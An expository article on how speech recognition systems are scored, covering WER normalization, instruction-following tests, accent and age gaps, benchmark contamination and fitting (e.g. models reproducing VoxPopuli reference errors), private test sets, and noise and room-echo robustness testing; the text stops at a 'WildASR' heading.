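The leaderboard's text normalization closely follows the rules that Radford and colleagues wrote for Whisper. Take a reference that reads "Um we've hired twenty-two people at our Leeds centre." and a system that writes "We have hired 22 people at our Leeds center". A plain comparison finds four errors in nine words, a WER of 44%, even though the system understood everything. The main steps change the reference as follows:

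1. Put everything in lower case: "um we've hired twenty-two people at our leeds centre."
2. Remove fillers such as "um" and "uh": "we've hired twenty-two people at our leeds centre."
3. Write contractions out in full: "we have hired twenty-two people at our leeds centre."
4. Remove punctuation: "we have hired twenty two people at our leeds centre"
5. Turn numbers into digits: "we have hired 22 people at our leeds centre"
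6. Use American spelling: "we have hired 22 people at our leeds center"

The system's output goes through the same steps, which change only its capital letters. The two texts are now identical, so the WER is zero.

The effect on real benchmarks can be nearly as large. Radford and colleagues saw WER fall by up to 50% on some datasets, usually because of an oddity in the references, such as a space in the middle of every contraction. To check whether their rules favored Whisper, they also scored the models with a normalizer from an independent project. The two normalizers gave similar results on most datasets, but on three others the Whisper rules lowered Whisper's WER noticeably more than the independent ones did. Two of these contain phone conversations, where the Whisper rules treat "you're" and "you are" as the same. The third contains sentences from the *Wall Street Journal*, where the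 rules treat "sixty-eight million dollars" and "$68 million" as the same.

Neither set of rules is clearly wrong. Most readers don't care whether a transcript has "you're" or "you are", so a normalizer that ignores the difference is closer to their judgment, but it also helps any system that differs from the references in that way. The Qatar Computing Research Institute's *ASR Leaderboard* uses a normalizer for Arabic and English that keeps contractions, so a system that writes "you are" for "you're" gets two errors, a substitution and an insertion. WERs from two leaderboards are comparable only if both use the same rules.

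The leaderboard's rules cannot remove some differences between datasets. The examples in *Preference-ASR* (Koluguri, Meister and colleagues, 2026) include SPGISpeech, whose references leave out repeated words and false starts, and AMI, whose references keep them. The rules delete "um" but not the second "I" in "I I think", so a system that writes down every word loses points on SPGISpeech, and one that omits repetitions and false starts loses points on AMI. In some GigaSpeech clips, several people talk but the reference covers only one of them, so a system that transcribes everyone gets an insertion error for every extra word.

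### Rankings change with the style a user wants

Normalization also removes differences that some users care about. A database may need "22", while a newsreader's script needs "twenty-two". A pronunciation coach wants every hesitation transcribed, but a manager reading minutes wants none. More and more systems let the user choose. For example, *Rumble-2-Flash* ('t Hart, 2026) presents a small recognizer with settings for number format, fillers and repeated words.

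Koluguri and colleagues built a test of whether systems follow such requests. They took clips from seven public datasets and had people check and correct the transcripts. A language model then wrote an instruction and a matching reference for each clip, and people checked those too. The test has 3,210 clips, with instructions about numbers and symbols, names, hesitations and repeated words, or capitals and punctuation. The scoring software skips any normalization step that would erase the requested style, so "twenty-two" counts as an error if the instruction asks for digits.

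The table gives the word error rate (WER) of the four models tested. The first column uses ordinary normalization and no instructions, and the other columns use instructions and the new scoring. Parakeet can't take instructions, so its scores are for its usual output.

| Model | Ordinary scoring | Numbers and symbols | Names | Hesitations and repeats | Capitals and punctuation | All clips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
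| Canary-Qwen-2.5B | 5.64 | 11.32 | 4.90 | 10.63 | 10.04 | 8.36 |
| Qwen3-Omni-30B | 5.66 | 9.84 | 12.68 | 9.90 | 9.82 | 10.34 |
| Parakeet v3 | 6.09 | 11.16 | 4.97 | 10.93 | 9.40 | 8.35 |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 13.79 | 11.10 | 5.28 | 10.79 | 27.23 | 12.64 |

Canary-Qwen and Qwen3-Omni are practically tied under ordinary scoring. With instructions, Qwen3-Omni is the best of the four models at formatting numbers and handling hesitations, but by far the worst on names. The instruction for names lists some that might occur in the clip, including some that don't, and Qwen3-Omni often inserted the absent names into the transcript. Canary-Qwen mostly did not follow its instructions, so it avoided this mistake.

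The overall WER in the last column is itself a misleading average. Parakeet has the lowest error rate in this test of following instructions, although it received none. About half of the clips test capitals and punctuation, where Parakeet's usual output happened to score well, and it didn't have Qwen3-Omni's trouble with names. Someone who wants numbers written as digits and doesn't need a list of names would do better to use the numbers column and choose Qwen3-Omni.

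Phi-4's results depend even more on the instructions. Under ordinary scoring, its WER on the clips with hesitations fell from 50% to 10% when the prompt included instructions for handling them. Koluguri and colleagues attribute the 50% to the model removing hesitations by default. Those removals seem unlikely to explain such a high rate, particularly since ordinary normalization deletes fillers anyway, so the model may also have failed outright on some clips. Instructions about capitals instead raised its WER in that category from 5.9% to 27.2% under the new scoring. On clips without special requests, rewording the general prompt changed its WER from 4.4% to 3.9%. That difference is about as large as the gap between first and seventh place on the leaderboard in March, so a published score may not hold for a user who words the prompt differently.

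### Groups of speakers

A small group of speakers has little effect on the average score, even if the system works badly for them. If a group supplies 2% of the words in a test and has a WER of 30%, while everyone else has 5%, the overall WER is 5.5%. Halving the group's error rate would lower the overall WER only to 5.2%. A developer could get the same improvement by lowering everyone else's WER from 5% to 4.7%, which may well be easier.

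Many groups of speakers are missing from the tests. *AfriSpeech-MultiBench* (2025), a benchmark of African-accented English, notes that the leaderboard's datasets contain mostly North American and British speakers. Hugging Face has begun to add other groups. *The Open ASR Leaderboard Adds Its First Global South Language* (Bezzam, Banga and colleagues) introduced test sets of Indian English and Hindi with 4,888 speakers, and *Egyptian and Nigerian English join the Open ASR Leaderboard* (Bezzam, 2026) announced two more accents in November.

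Hugging Face also publishes separate averages for US and non-US accents, and for scripted and conversational speech, based on recordings it keeps private. The non-US average combines Australian, British, Canadian and Indian speakers. Those groups can have very different error rates, as Canadian and Indian speakers did in the noise test by Ginjala and colleagues. Hugging Face withholds the score for each accent so that developers can't target a particular one, but this also means that a company with customers in India can't look up the score for Indian speakers.

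Age can matter more than accent. In *Speech Recognition for Early Learning*, DrivenData retrained Qwen3-ASR-1.7B on 372 hours of children's speech. The retrained model's WER was 31% for ages 3 and 4, 11% for ages 5 to 7, 10% for ages 8 to 11 and 5% for ages 12 and over. The plain mean of these four figures is 14%, less than half the error rate a preschool would see.

Without such training, results for young children are much worse. In June 2025, DrivenData tested Whisper and KidWhisper, a version of Whisper trained further on a small amount of child speech, on three sets of recordings of preschoolers. WER ranged from 40% to 76%, compared with 6% to 7% for leading systems on adults. Age is probably the main reason, since young children shorten words and swap sounds ("nana" for banana, "ephelant" for elephant). But the adult figures come from the Open ASR Leaderboard, which uses different recordings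 and tasks, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of age. The 5% in the oldest group comes from recordings of individual speech sounds, so it is weak evidence of how well the model would transcribe teenagers in conversation.

A person's voice also changes with mood and surroundings. Ayllon, Baird and colleagues (2026), in *RW-Voice-EQ Bench*, test recognizers separately under four conditions:

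- **Accents:** speakers with a range of English accents.
- **Emotions:** positive speech, subdued negative speech such as sadness, and agitated negative speech such as anger.
- **Background audio:** music, or noise such as traffic and restaurant chatter, behind a single main speaker.
- **Conversation:** several people who sometimes talk at once.

They group speakers by accent in three ways: by whether English is a native, second or foreign language where the speaker comes from, by whether the speaker is a native speaker, and by whether the speaker uses standard American English. A native speaker with a strong regional American accent belongs to the favored group in the first two groupings but possibly not in the third, so a system that performs poorly on regional accents could look fair by one measure and unfair by another.

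Ayllon and colleagues at the voice AI company Hume AI conclude that these conditions expose failures that tests on clean speech miss, and that developers should report a profile of scores instead of a single one. Yet Hume AI's own public ranking for the benchmark sorts systems by the plain mean of the four conditions. A ranking needs some default order, and an average is the obvious choice, but a reader who cares about noisy restaurants can sort by the individual scores listed beside it.

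### When an average is useful

The Open ASR Leaderboard's datasets and scripts are public, so developers can score a new model without recording or transcribing anything, and anyone who doubts a result can repeat it. The maintainers check the scripts that developers submit and run the models on the same type of hardware. Averaging over eight test sets also limits the influence of any one set's quirks, and a suspiciously good score on one set stands out against the system's other scores.

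The experiment by Likhomanenko and colleagues suggested that large differences in the average are a better guide than small ones. The ten best systems in March 2026 were within 0.63 points of each other. The first two were only 0.05 points apart, which could easily be chance, so choosing between them on accuracy alone would be unwise. But a system with an average of 15% is unlikely to be the best choice for ordinary English recordings, and few buyers would need to test it.

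The leaderboard is therefore a good way to draw up a shortlist. Suppose a hospital needs transcripts of long consultations in English and Spanish, and can't send recordings to an outside company. Of the six systems in the March table, it can rule out Canary Qwen, which handles only English, and the commercial services from ElevenLabs and AssemblyAI. It can also rule out Whisper, which had a higher WER on long English recordings than Cohere Transcribe or Parakeet v3 and was slower than both. That leaves Cohere Transcribe and Parakeet for the hospital to try on its own consultations. Cohere Transcribe had a lower WER on long English recordings (9.7% against 10.7%) and on Spanish (2.8% against 3.7%), but Parakeet was more than twice as fast on long audio.

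## Models fitted to public benchmarks

Shortlisting models by their leaderboard WER can favor models that have learned patterns found only in the benchmark over models that transcribe better. *Towards Quantifying Benchmark Optimization in ASR Models* (Lebryk, Ayllon and colleagues, 2026) calls a gain in score from such patterns benchmark optimization. It can happen without cheating. For example, a developer who trains twenty versions of a model and releases the one with the best public scores is selecting partly for versions that happen to suit the quirks of those tests.

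### Test data in the training data

The most direct way to inflate a score is to train on the test recordings and their transcripts. *Subtitle-Aligned Fine-Tuning of Whisper for Swiss German ASR* (Akeret, 2026) measured the effect of this on turning Swiss German speech into Standard German text. On a public test set, Whisper Large v3 had a word error rate (WER) of about 28.6% without extra training, and 25.6% after training on 1,367 hours of other Swiss recordings, mostly broadcasts. Training it instead on the test set itself, and on no other Swiss German, gave a WER of 13.9%. A preliminary run with Phi-4-Multimodal, which has an LLM decoder, reached 3.9%.

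Much of that gain probably comes from matching the references' style. Swiss German has no standard spelling, so the model is in effect translating, and most sentences have several correct versions. Akeret counts almost half of the 25.6% as valid differences, such as another tense or word order. A model trained on the test set can learn which version the references use.

Akeret concludes that contamination, meaning test data in the training data, also inflated the best published results for Swiss German, 17.1% and 17.5%. The evidence for this is weaker. The 17.1% comes from a different, private test set. The published description of the system that scored 17.5% lists the test set alongside the training datasets but doesn't make clear how the developer used it, and nobody can check because the developer has since withdrawn the model.

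A recognizer with an LLM decoder may also have trained on the test transcripts as plain text. LibriSpeech's sentences come from books on Project Gutenberg, and many of Common Voice's come from Wikipedia, both standard sources of LLM training text. In *Evaluation of LLMs in Speech is Often Flawed*, Tseng, Parcollet and colleagues (2025) searched the Pile, a public collection of such text. They found 6,873 of the 11,126 sentences in LibriSpeech's development and test portions (62%), and 10,388 of the 32,796 in the same portions of Common Voice's English data (32%).

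To measure the effect, they trained LLMs from scratch, with and without 82 extra books that contain LibriSpeech test sentences. They then connected LLMs of 6.9 billion parameters to a speech encoder and trained the connection on LibriSpeech's training portion. Averaged over the four development and test sets, WER on the leaked sentences was 5.2% without the books and 5.0% with them, though it fell on two of the sets and rose on the other two. Average WER fell more on sentences that had not leaked, from 5.4% to 5.1%, so memorized sentences can't explain the improvement.

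With the books in its training text, the LLM gave leaked sentences a higher probability, including when it was part of a speech recognizer, but the change was too small to alter many transcripts. The effect could be larger in commercial systems, because it grew with the size of the LLM and when the books appeared twice in the training text. Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, found that some public LLMs can reproduce complete test questions and answers from text benchmarks, so a developer who builds a recognizer on a public LLM can't assume that the LLM's training text was free of test data.

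Leaking test inputs together with their answers appears to inflate scores much more than leaking the answers alone. *Overestimation in LLM Evaluation* reports that BLEU rose substantially when an LLM's training data included both the test sentences and their translations. The equivalent in speech recognition is training on test audio and its transcripts, as in the Swiss German experiment.

### Similar recordings and transcript conventions

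Developers can also look for training data that closely resembles a particular test set, which Hugging Face gives as one reason for adding private recordings to its leaderboard. This is less clear-cut than training on the test set itself, because adding thousands of hours of parliamentary speeches does make a model better at parliamentary speeches. But the gain may not extend to other kinds of speech. For example, a model that Likhomanenko and colleagues trained on Common Voice did badly on social media videos.

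A model can learn a benchmark's transcription habits too. VoxPopuli's reference transcripts have "Mr" where LibriSpeech's have "Mister". Developers used to handle such differences by writing separate text-processing rules for each benchmark. Leaderboards now apply a single procedure to all output, which removes the benefit of such rules. But Lebryk and colleagues point out that a model can make the same adjustments internally if something in the audio indicates which benchmark a clip comes from.

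### Three probes for benchmark optimization

Lebryk and colleagues tested 11 open models on VoxPopuli and, for some probes, LibriSpeech. Each probe uses passages where the audio alone would not lead a model to the exact wording of the reference. A model that still produces that wording far more often than chance would explain has probably learned something about the benchmark.

One test relies on errors in VoxPopuli's reference transcripts. *Measuring benchmark optimization in speech recognition*, by Lebryk, Bezzam and Baird, describes a clip in which the speaker begins "Thank you, Mr President", but the reference transcript begins "Mr President". Six of the 11 models also left out "Thank you".

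To find such errors without checking every clip by hand, the researchers ran four models chosen for their accuracy on individual speech sounds and flagged the places where all four made the same correction to the reference. They found 1,113 apparent errors in 745 clips, or 40% of the clips and about 3% of the words. In a part of the dataset that people had corrected, 93% of the flagged errors were among the human corrections. The four models were also among the 11 being tested, so the researchers scored each of them only on errors that the other three had flagged.

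The six models with the lowest WER on VoxPopuli (5.4% to 5.8%) reproduced 18% to 30% of the errors, while the models with a WER of 6.5% or more reproduced at most 10%. On the errors that people had found, the rates were roughly double or more, at 38% to 52% for the first group and 7% to 19% for the second, but the models ranked in nearly the same order.

Part of this relationship is automatic, since reproducing an error in the reference lowers WER. A perfect transcript would have a WER of about 3% on this test, and a model can only score below that by reproducing some of the reference's errors. Reproducing 30% of them, as Cohere Transcribe did, would lower a model's WER by about 0.9 points compared with reproducing none, or about 0.1 points in an average over eight test sets. This is enough to reorder the nearly tied systems at the top of the leaderboard, but not to lift a mediocre model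 to first place.

For the masked-number probe, the researchers silenced a number wherever it occurred in a clip and checked whether the model still wrote it. They used numbers because context rarely determines them. One model still wrote "2011" when the year was silenced in a VoxPopuli clip that mentions "the 2011 draft budget". Cohere Transcribe recovered 27% of the silenced numbers on VoxPopuli. On the two-thirds that were hardest to guess from the text, it recovered 36%, while Qwen3-ASR-0.6B and Kimi-Audio recovered 7% and Moonshine none. On LibriSpeech, some of the best-scoring models recovered 30% to 40%.

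Memorized text could account for some of the LibriSpeech result, given how many of its sentences are in LLM training data. To separate the contribution of the audio from that of the text, the researchers calculated what they call audio lift:

λ(r) = [ln p(r | clip) − ln p(r | silence)] / (number of characters in r)

Here r is the missing number, and p is the probability the model assigns to it given the surrounding words of the transcript. The first term uses the clip with only the number silenced, and the second uses a completely silent clip. A positive value means the rest of the audio made the number more likely. This can be legitimate, because the rest of the audio includes later words in the sentence.

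Comparing different voices reading the same sentence is more informative. For Cohere Transcribe, the lift averaged 1.52 on the original recordings but 0.54 when a synthetic voice unconnected with the benchmark read the same words. For Canary-Qwen, it fell from 1.22 to 0.77. Whisper's lift rose from 0.70 to 1.01, so poor synthetic speech probably doesn't explain the drop in the other models.

The remaining probe concerns spellings that sound identical, such as "any one" and "anyone", both of which occur in LibriSpeech's references. Let a be the share of clips with "any one" in the reference for which the model also writes "any one", and let b be the corresponding share for "anyone". The switch rate is the smaller of the two:

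s = min(a, b)

A model that always writes "anyone" has a = 0 and b = 1, so its switch rate is zero. A model that writes "any one" at random with probability p, regardless of the clip, has a = p and b = 1 − p, so its switch rate, the smaller of the two, can't exceed 50%. A switch rate reliably above 50% therefore means the model's spelling depends on the clip. A model that always matched the reference would score 100%.

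Eight of the 11 models exceeded 50% on "any one" and "anyone". On "Mr" and "Mister", six were significantly above 50%, and some reached about 90%. This is the mildest of the three behaviors, since either spelling is a correct transcript. It may also have a more innocent explanation, because a language model could choose a suitable spelling from the surrounding words alone if they show that the sentence comes from an old novel or a parliamentary speech.

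### What triggers the behavior

To test whether the words alone caused the errors, Lebryk and colleagues generated the same words in different synthetic voices. In the "Thank you, Mr President" example, five models still left out "Thank you" when the full sentence was spoken in a clone of the original speaker's voice. With a clone of someone recorded in the European Parliament after all the models had finished training, only Phi-4 left it out. With a generic synthetic voice, every model included it. The pattern was similar across the whole set of errors, though weaker for some models.

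They also collected real recordings of the European Parliament from June 2026, following VoxPopuli's original procedure. In another test, they left the VoxPopuli clips unchanged but added eight seconds of ordinary conversation at the end. The table shows the percentage of flagged reference errors that each model reproduced.

| Model | VoxPopuli | VoxPopuli with conversation added | New parliamentary recordings |
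|---|---|---|---|
| Cohere Transcribe | 30 | 6 | 12 |
| Canary-Qwen-2.5B | 23 | 5 | 15 |
| Granite Speech 4.1 2B | 21 | 20 | 12 |
| Higgs Audio v3 8B | 21 | 3 | 17 |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 19 | 5 | 19 |
| Parakeet v2 | 18 | 6 | 12 |
| Qwen3-ASR-0.6B | 9 | 4 | 9 |
| Moonshine Streaming | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| Voxtral Mini 3B | 4 | 3 | 13 |
| Kimi-Audio 7B | 3 | 4 | 14 |
| Whisper Large v3 | 2 | 2 | 7 |

The added conversation was unrelated to the words before it, but it removed most of the effect in five of the six models at the top of the table. Conversely, adding VoxPopuli audio to clones of the new speakers raised the rate in the same five models by 4 to 10 points more than adding other speech did. These models evidently respond to the sound of the whole clip, which could include the voice, the microphone or the room. Noise stopped the behavior in only some of the models, so the behavior can still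 raise scores on a noisy copy of an old benchmark.

The new parliamentary recordings contain different sentences and errors from VoxPopuli, so the last column is better for comparing models with each other than for comparing a model with its own VoxPopuli score. On VoxPopuli, the first six models reproduced 22% of the errors on average and the other five reproduced 5%. On the new recordings, the averages were 14.5% and 10.7%. Most of the gap between the groups is therefore specific to the VoxPopuli test set or very similar recordings. Phi-4 is an exception, as its rate was the same on both.

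The models can usually recognize the words they leave out. On a set of clips that open with an audible "thank you", Cohere Transcribe omitted the phrase every time, but included it 94% of the time when the researchers cut the clips down to the opening words. Phi-4 also omitted the phrase from every transcript, but included it 61% of the time when asked to translate the same audio into Spanish.

The researchers also measured how a model's internal features changed when parliamentary audio followed a clip, then removed that change while the model transcribed VoxPopuli. This cut the rate of reproduced errors by 82% to 92% in Cohere Transcribe, Canary-Qwen and Parakeet. In the models that responded, WER rose against the original references but fell by 25% to 40% against corrected ones, so the benchmark would have ranked the more accurate version of the model lower.

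### What remains uncertain

The experiments don't show how training produced this behavior. One possible cause is ordinary training on VoxPopuli's public training set, whose reference transcripts presumably omit the same courtesies. Lebryk and colleagues also mention leaked test data and selecting models by benchmark score. They note that most of the models with high rates trained on less than a million hours of audio, compared with 40 million for Qwen3-ASR, so a single dataset may have influenced them more. The developers disclose too little about their training data to determine the cause.

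Overlap between the training and test speakers does not explain the high rates. In the version of VoxPopuli that Hugging Face distributes, 40% of the speakers in the test portion also appear in the training portion, but the six models with high rates reproduced 22% of the errors for those speakers and 26% for everyone else.

The study covers only two benchmarks, and the probe based on reference errors covers only VoxPopuli, which has unusually many such errors. All 11 models are open, so the results don't cover commercial services. The researchers also have a commercial interest in the subject. They work for Hume AI, which runs its own benchmark on private recordings and, in *Introducing Real World VoiceEQ*, offers to evaluate other companies' models with it. Their code is public, however, and Hugging Face has added a "Benchmark fitting" tab to the Open ASR Leaderboard that reports two of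 the analyses.

### Correcting the references

The simplest response to a flawed reference is to correct it, as the testing firm Artificial Analysis did for 628 VoxPopuli clips in *AA-WER v2.0* (2026). WER on those clips fell by 3.5 points on average. Whisper's fell by 5.1 points, which fits its low rate of reproduced errors, since it had been penalized for accurate transcripts under the old references. WER rose only for Google's Chirp 2, by 1.4 points, possibly because it had reproduced many of the old errors.

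Financial calls from Earnings22 needed even more correction, and WER on them fell by 5.6 points on average. Artificial Analysis dropped the AMI meetings because correcting them would have required too many judgment calls. Older benchmarks have the same problem. *Toward Zero Oracle Word Error Rate on the Switchboard Benchmark* (2022) presents corrected references for a long-established test of phone conversations. Most of the changes restored contractions that a script had expanded regardless of what the speaker said.

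Some differences between a transcript and a reference are matters of style that correction can't resolve. *Style-agnostic evaluation of ASR using multiple reference transcripts* (McNamara, del Río Fernández and colleagues, 2024) scored systems against several references written in contrasting styles, so systems gain less by guessing one transcriber's habits. It found that published WERs probably overstate the number of substantive errors by a wide margin.

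Once the reference transcripts are corrected, a model no longer scores higher by repeating their old mistakes. But Artificial Analysis has published its corrections, so developers can train on those too.

### Private test sets

Ayllon and colleagues call withheld test sets "not merely desirable but necessary". In May 2026, Hugging Face added about 30 hours of private English recordings from the data companies Appen and DataoceanAI to its leaderboard. Developers submit a model, and Hugging Face runs it on the recordings. Artificial Analysis gives half the weight in its ranking to a private set of 469 recordings of people reading out requests and other text that a voice assistant might receive.

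Wei Chu, a speech researcher, pointed out in a comment on Hugging Face's announcement that Appen and DataoceanAI also sell training data to companies that develop speech recognizers. Hugging Face has asked both suppliers not to give the test recordings to their clients, but it concedes that similar recordings from the same supplier could still help a model. It weights the two suppliers equally so that a customer of one gains less of an advantage, but a developer who buys from both would still benefit on the whole test. Partly for this reason, the leaderboard's default average excludes the private data, so most visitors see a ranking based only on public data.

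Outsiders also can't check a private test's references for errors, and VoxPopuli shows how common such errors can be. Testing a commercial service on private recordings means sending them to the company, so they are no longer entirely secret.

Rankings can change on private data. On Hume AI's recordings, Qwen3-ASR-1.7B had the lowest average WER of the open models (7.4%), although Cohere Transcribe was ahead of it on the public leaderboard in March. Benchmark optimization could have contributed to the change in ranking, but Hume's recordings also contain more noise, emotion and conversation, so the two models may just have different strengths.

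### Hidden test servers

A stricter arrangement keeps everything on the organizers' computer. *The ML-SUPERB 2.0 Challenge* (Chen, Meng and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2025 competition covering 149 languages, in which entrants uploaded their models to a server with no internet connection. They saw their final scores but not the audio, the references or their models' output. They also didn't know which accents and dialects the test included.

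This prevents anyone from studying the test, but a model could still have been trained on some of the recordings without its developers knowing, because Chen and colleagues assembled the test from existing speech datasets and let entrants train on almost anything. The rule against internet connections also excludes services that run only on their owner's computers, including many products a buyer would want to compare.

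Srivastav and colleagues rely partly on licenses to protect their public test sets. Each of the leaderboard's rankings includes at least one dataset whose license forbids commercial use, which should discourage companies from training on it but can't prevent it. *PazaBench* (2026), a benchmark for African languages, advises readers to treat its scores as relative comparisons because the models may have trained on the test data. But relative comparisons can also mislead if only some of the models trained on that data.

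### Recordings made after training

A recording made after a model's training ended cannot have been in its training data. Many sources of speech keep producing new material, so a test built from recent recordings can be public and still be new to the model. Besides the parliamentary recordings from June 2026, Lebryk and colleagues collected audiobooks from 14 volunteers who began recording only after every model's training was complete. They recommend that benchmark developers separate training and test data at least by date or speaker, because a random split puts nearly identical recordings in both sets.

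New audio still needs careful transcription. The new parliamentary reference transcripts left out opening courtesies, as the old ones did, and every model reproduced some of these errors. Testers also need to know when a model's training ended, which may be hard to find out for a commercial service that changes without notice. Once a test set is public, it can enter the training data of later models, so someone has to keep collecting and transcribing new recordings.

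## Testing against noise, rooms and recording channels

Someone has to transcribe a new recording before it can be used as a test, which is slow. To test a model in noise, researchers usually take clear recordings that already have reference transcripts and add sound effects such as traffic noise or room echo. The words don't change, so the transcripts still apply. Because the model transcribes the same sentences with and without the noise, any extra errors must come from the noise.

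### Mixing noise at a chosen level

A digital recording is a long list of numbers, called samples, that trace the sound wave. Its power is the average of the squared samples. The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) compares the power of the speech, Ps, with the power of the noise, Pn, in decibels:

SNR = 10 log₁₀(Ps / Pn)

At a signal-to-noise ratio of 20 dB, the speech has 100 times the power of the noise. At 10 dB it has 10 times the power, and at 0 dB the two are equal. Below 0 dB, the noise is stronger.

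To reach a target SNR of T decibels, the tester multiplies every noise sample n(t) by a factor a and adds the result to the speech s(t):

y(t) = s(t) + a · n(t)

Multiplying the samples by a multiplies their power by a², so the target is met when

T = 10 log₁₀(Ps / (a² · Pn))

and solving for a gives

a = √(Ps / Pn) · 10^(−T/20)

If the speech and noise start with equal power, the square root is 1, and a is 0.316 for 10 dB, 1 for 0 dB and 3.16 for −10 dB. If the noise starts with four times the power of the speech, each value of a is half as large.

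Fang, Xie and Liu (2026) use a typical method in *Boosting ASR Robustness via Test-Time Reinforcement Learning with Audio-Text Semantic Rewards*. They mixed eight kinds of noise, including airport announcements, typing and munching, into the harder test portion of LibriSpeech at 10 dB.

Two tests labeled "10 dB" can differ in difficulty. If a speaker pauses for half of a clip, the average speech power over the whole clip is half the power while the person is talking, so a mixture labeled 10 dB has a signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) of 13 dB during speech. *FFASR* (Saini, Bezzam and colleagues, 2026), which tests recognizers on distant speech, avoids this by measuring power only where software detects speech.

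The kind of noise also matters. White noise is a steady hiss, while café noise rises and falls, so speech comes through in the quieter moments. In *Speech recognition in adverse conditions*, Katkov, Liotta and Vietti (2026) therefore report the SNR and estimate how much of the speech remains audible under each kind of noise. Background chatter can also cause a recognizer to mistake other people's words for the speaker's.

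### Echo, distance and phone lines

If someone claps once in an empty room, a microphone picks up the clap and then a fading series of reflections from the walls. That response to a very short sound is the room's impulse response, h. Every sample of speech sets off the same series of reflections, scaled to the sample's size, and the microphone records the sum. Mathematicians call this sum a convolution:

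y(t) = Σ h(τ) · s(t − τ)

where the sum runs over all delays τ. In a room with a single reflection, arriving 50 milliseconds late at half strength, the recording would be y(t) = s(t) + 0.5 · s(t − 50 ms). Real rooms have so many reflections that they merge into a tail, which runs the end of one speech sound into the next. The usual measure of this is RT60, the time the sound takes to fade by 60 dB.

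A tester can measure an impulse response in a real room or calculate one. The simplest calculations trace sound along straight lines as it bounces off the walls, but this leaves out how low-frequency sounds bend around furniture. Saini and colleagues use a slower simulation of the sound waves for frequencies up to 2,000 Hz, and the straight-line method above that.

Moving the microphone away from the speaker weakens the direct sound much more than the reflections, so distant speech has more echo even in the same room. Noise has a position in the room too. The full recipe of Saini and colleagues gives each sound source its own impulse response:

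y = h_s ∗ s + Σ h_k ∗ n_k + d

Here ∗ means convolution, h_s applies to the speaker and h_k to noise source k, and d is the hiss from the microphone's electronics. If the speaker walks around, h_s changes during the recording.

Traditional phone lines remove the higher frequencies of speech. They carry 8,000 samples per second, so they can represent only frequencies below 4,000 Hz, but most of the energy of consonants lies between 2,000 and 8,000 Hz. The codec, the software that compresses the call, then removes more detail. When a voice is too loud, the equipment cuts off the peaks of the wave, which is called clipping. A tester can imitate phone audio and clipping with a few lines of code.

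Adding a second voice to a test recording is no harder than adding noise, but the tester then has to decide whose words belong in the correct transcript. A dictation program should ignore a colleague at the next desk, while a meeting transcript should include everyone.

### Whisper's noise test in 2022

Radford and colleagues added either white noise or the murmur of a crowded pub to the clean test recordings of LibriSpeech, then compared Whisper with 14 other models. Twelve of these were trained on LibriSpeech, and the other two, from NVIDIA, were trained on a mixture of datasets that included it.

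At 40 dB, where the noise is very faint, many of the 14 models made fewer errors than Whisper. This is unsurprising, because the recordings closely resembled their training data. But in pub noise below 10 dB, all 14 made more errors than Whisper, including the NVIDIA models, which were the most accurate in light noise. The next best model, which had its final training on LibriSpeech alone, lost accuracy even faster than the NVIDIA models.

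The ranking on clear audiobooks would therefore have been a poor guide to choosing a recognizer for a pub. Whisper may have done better because its training audio was more varied or because its decoder had learned from far more text, but the test doesn't separate these explanations.

### Speech Robust Bench

*Speech Robust Bench* (Shah, Solans and colleagues, 2024) extended this approach to 114 scenarios. It started with English and Spanish audiobooks and English TED talks, and added recorded noise at 10, 20, 30 and 40 dB, room echo, sound filters, and special effects such as changes of speed and pitch. It also included synthetic voices, and real recordings of accented speakers, meetings and dinner parties.

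Their measure of robustness is WER degradation, the rise in word error rate caused by a scenario:

WERD = WER(scenario) − WER(clean)

Before averaging, they divide this rise by a difficulty score, which estimates how much the scenario harms sound quality. They compute the score with software that predicts how people would rate a recording, then rescale it to average 50 across scenarios. A rise of 10 points therefore counts three times as much in a scenario with a difficulty of 25 as in one with a difficulty of 75. They weight the results this way because a good recognizer should be less likely to fail on a recording that sounds nearly perfect.

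The table shows nine English models. The second column gives WER in percent on clean speech, and the columns after it give the weighted rise. The last column averages nine categories, including some that the table omits.

| Model | Clean WER | Background noise | Special effects | Room echo | Distant microphones (real) | Average rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper Large v2 | 8.0 | 3.1 | 2.8 | 4.5 | 40.9 | 13.0 |
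| Parakeet RNN-T 1.1B | 5.9 | 4.2 | 6.4 | 11.8 | 48.3 | 15.0 |
| Whisper Medium | 7.9 | 2.8 | 3.5 | 5.2 | 41.8 | 15.4 |
| Parakeet CTC 1.1B | 6.0 | 4.2 | 9.6 | 13.5 | 44.6 | 15.9 |
| Canary 1B | 6.0 | 4.4 | 15.0 | 15.3 | 45.7 | 17.5 |
| wav2vec 2.0 Large, self-trained | 7.7 | 13.1 | 20.3 | 26.3 | 69.5 | 33.5 |
| HuBERT XL | 8.4 | 15.5 | 20.8 | 26.4 | 69.5 | 33.5 |
| Whisper Base | 9.6 | 8.7 | 22.5 | 17.9 | 63.9 | 33.6 |
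| wav2vec 2.0 Large | 9.7 | 19.0 | 24.1 | 37.3 | 77.3 | 42.4 |

NVIDIA's Canary ranked first on the Open ASR Leaderboard at the time, and Whisper Large ranked tenth. Canary also had the lower WER on clean speech, 6.0% against 8.0%. But Whisper Large ranked first for robustness, and Canary ranked fifth.

More than half of the gap between Canary and Whisper comes from special effects and room echo. Special effects such as pitch shifting are rare in dictation, but Canary would still be fifth if the average left them out. In background noise, the two models' weighted rises differ by only 1.3. These weighted figures can't be converted exactly into errors, but Canary began with a lead of 2 points, so it probably still made fewer errors than Whisper there.

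The weighting measures how bad a recording sounds, which is a poor guide to how hard the speech is to recognize. A clear recording of a strong accent sounds good, so errors on it count heavily. On accented Spanish, Canary's WER rose by 205 points, and weighting raised this to 700. Canary's average rise in Spanish was 120, ten times Whisper's. Without the accented recordings, it would have been about 24, compared with 13 for Whisper.

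Shah and colleagues found that larger models tended to be more robust, while the amount of training data made little difference. The models also varied in design, which could partly explain the weak effect of data. They did worse for women on audiobooks but worse for men on TED talks and meetings, so testing on only one dataset could have given a misleading result about which group the models served worse on the others.

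With the added background noise, the signal-to-noise ratio falls no lower than 10 dB. In the pub test, Whisper outperformed all its rivals below that level, so these results are a poor guide to performance in very noisy places.

### WildASR

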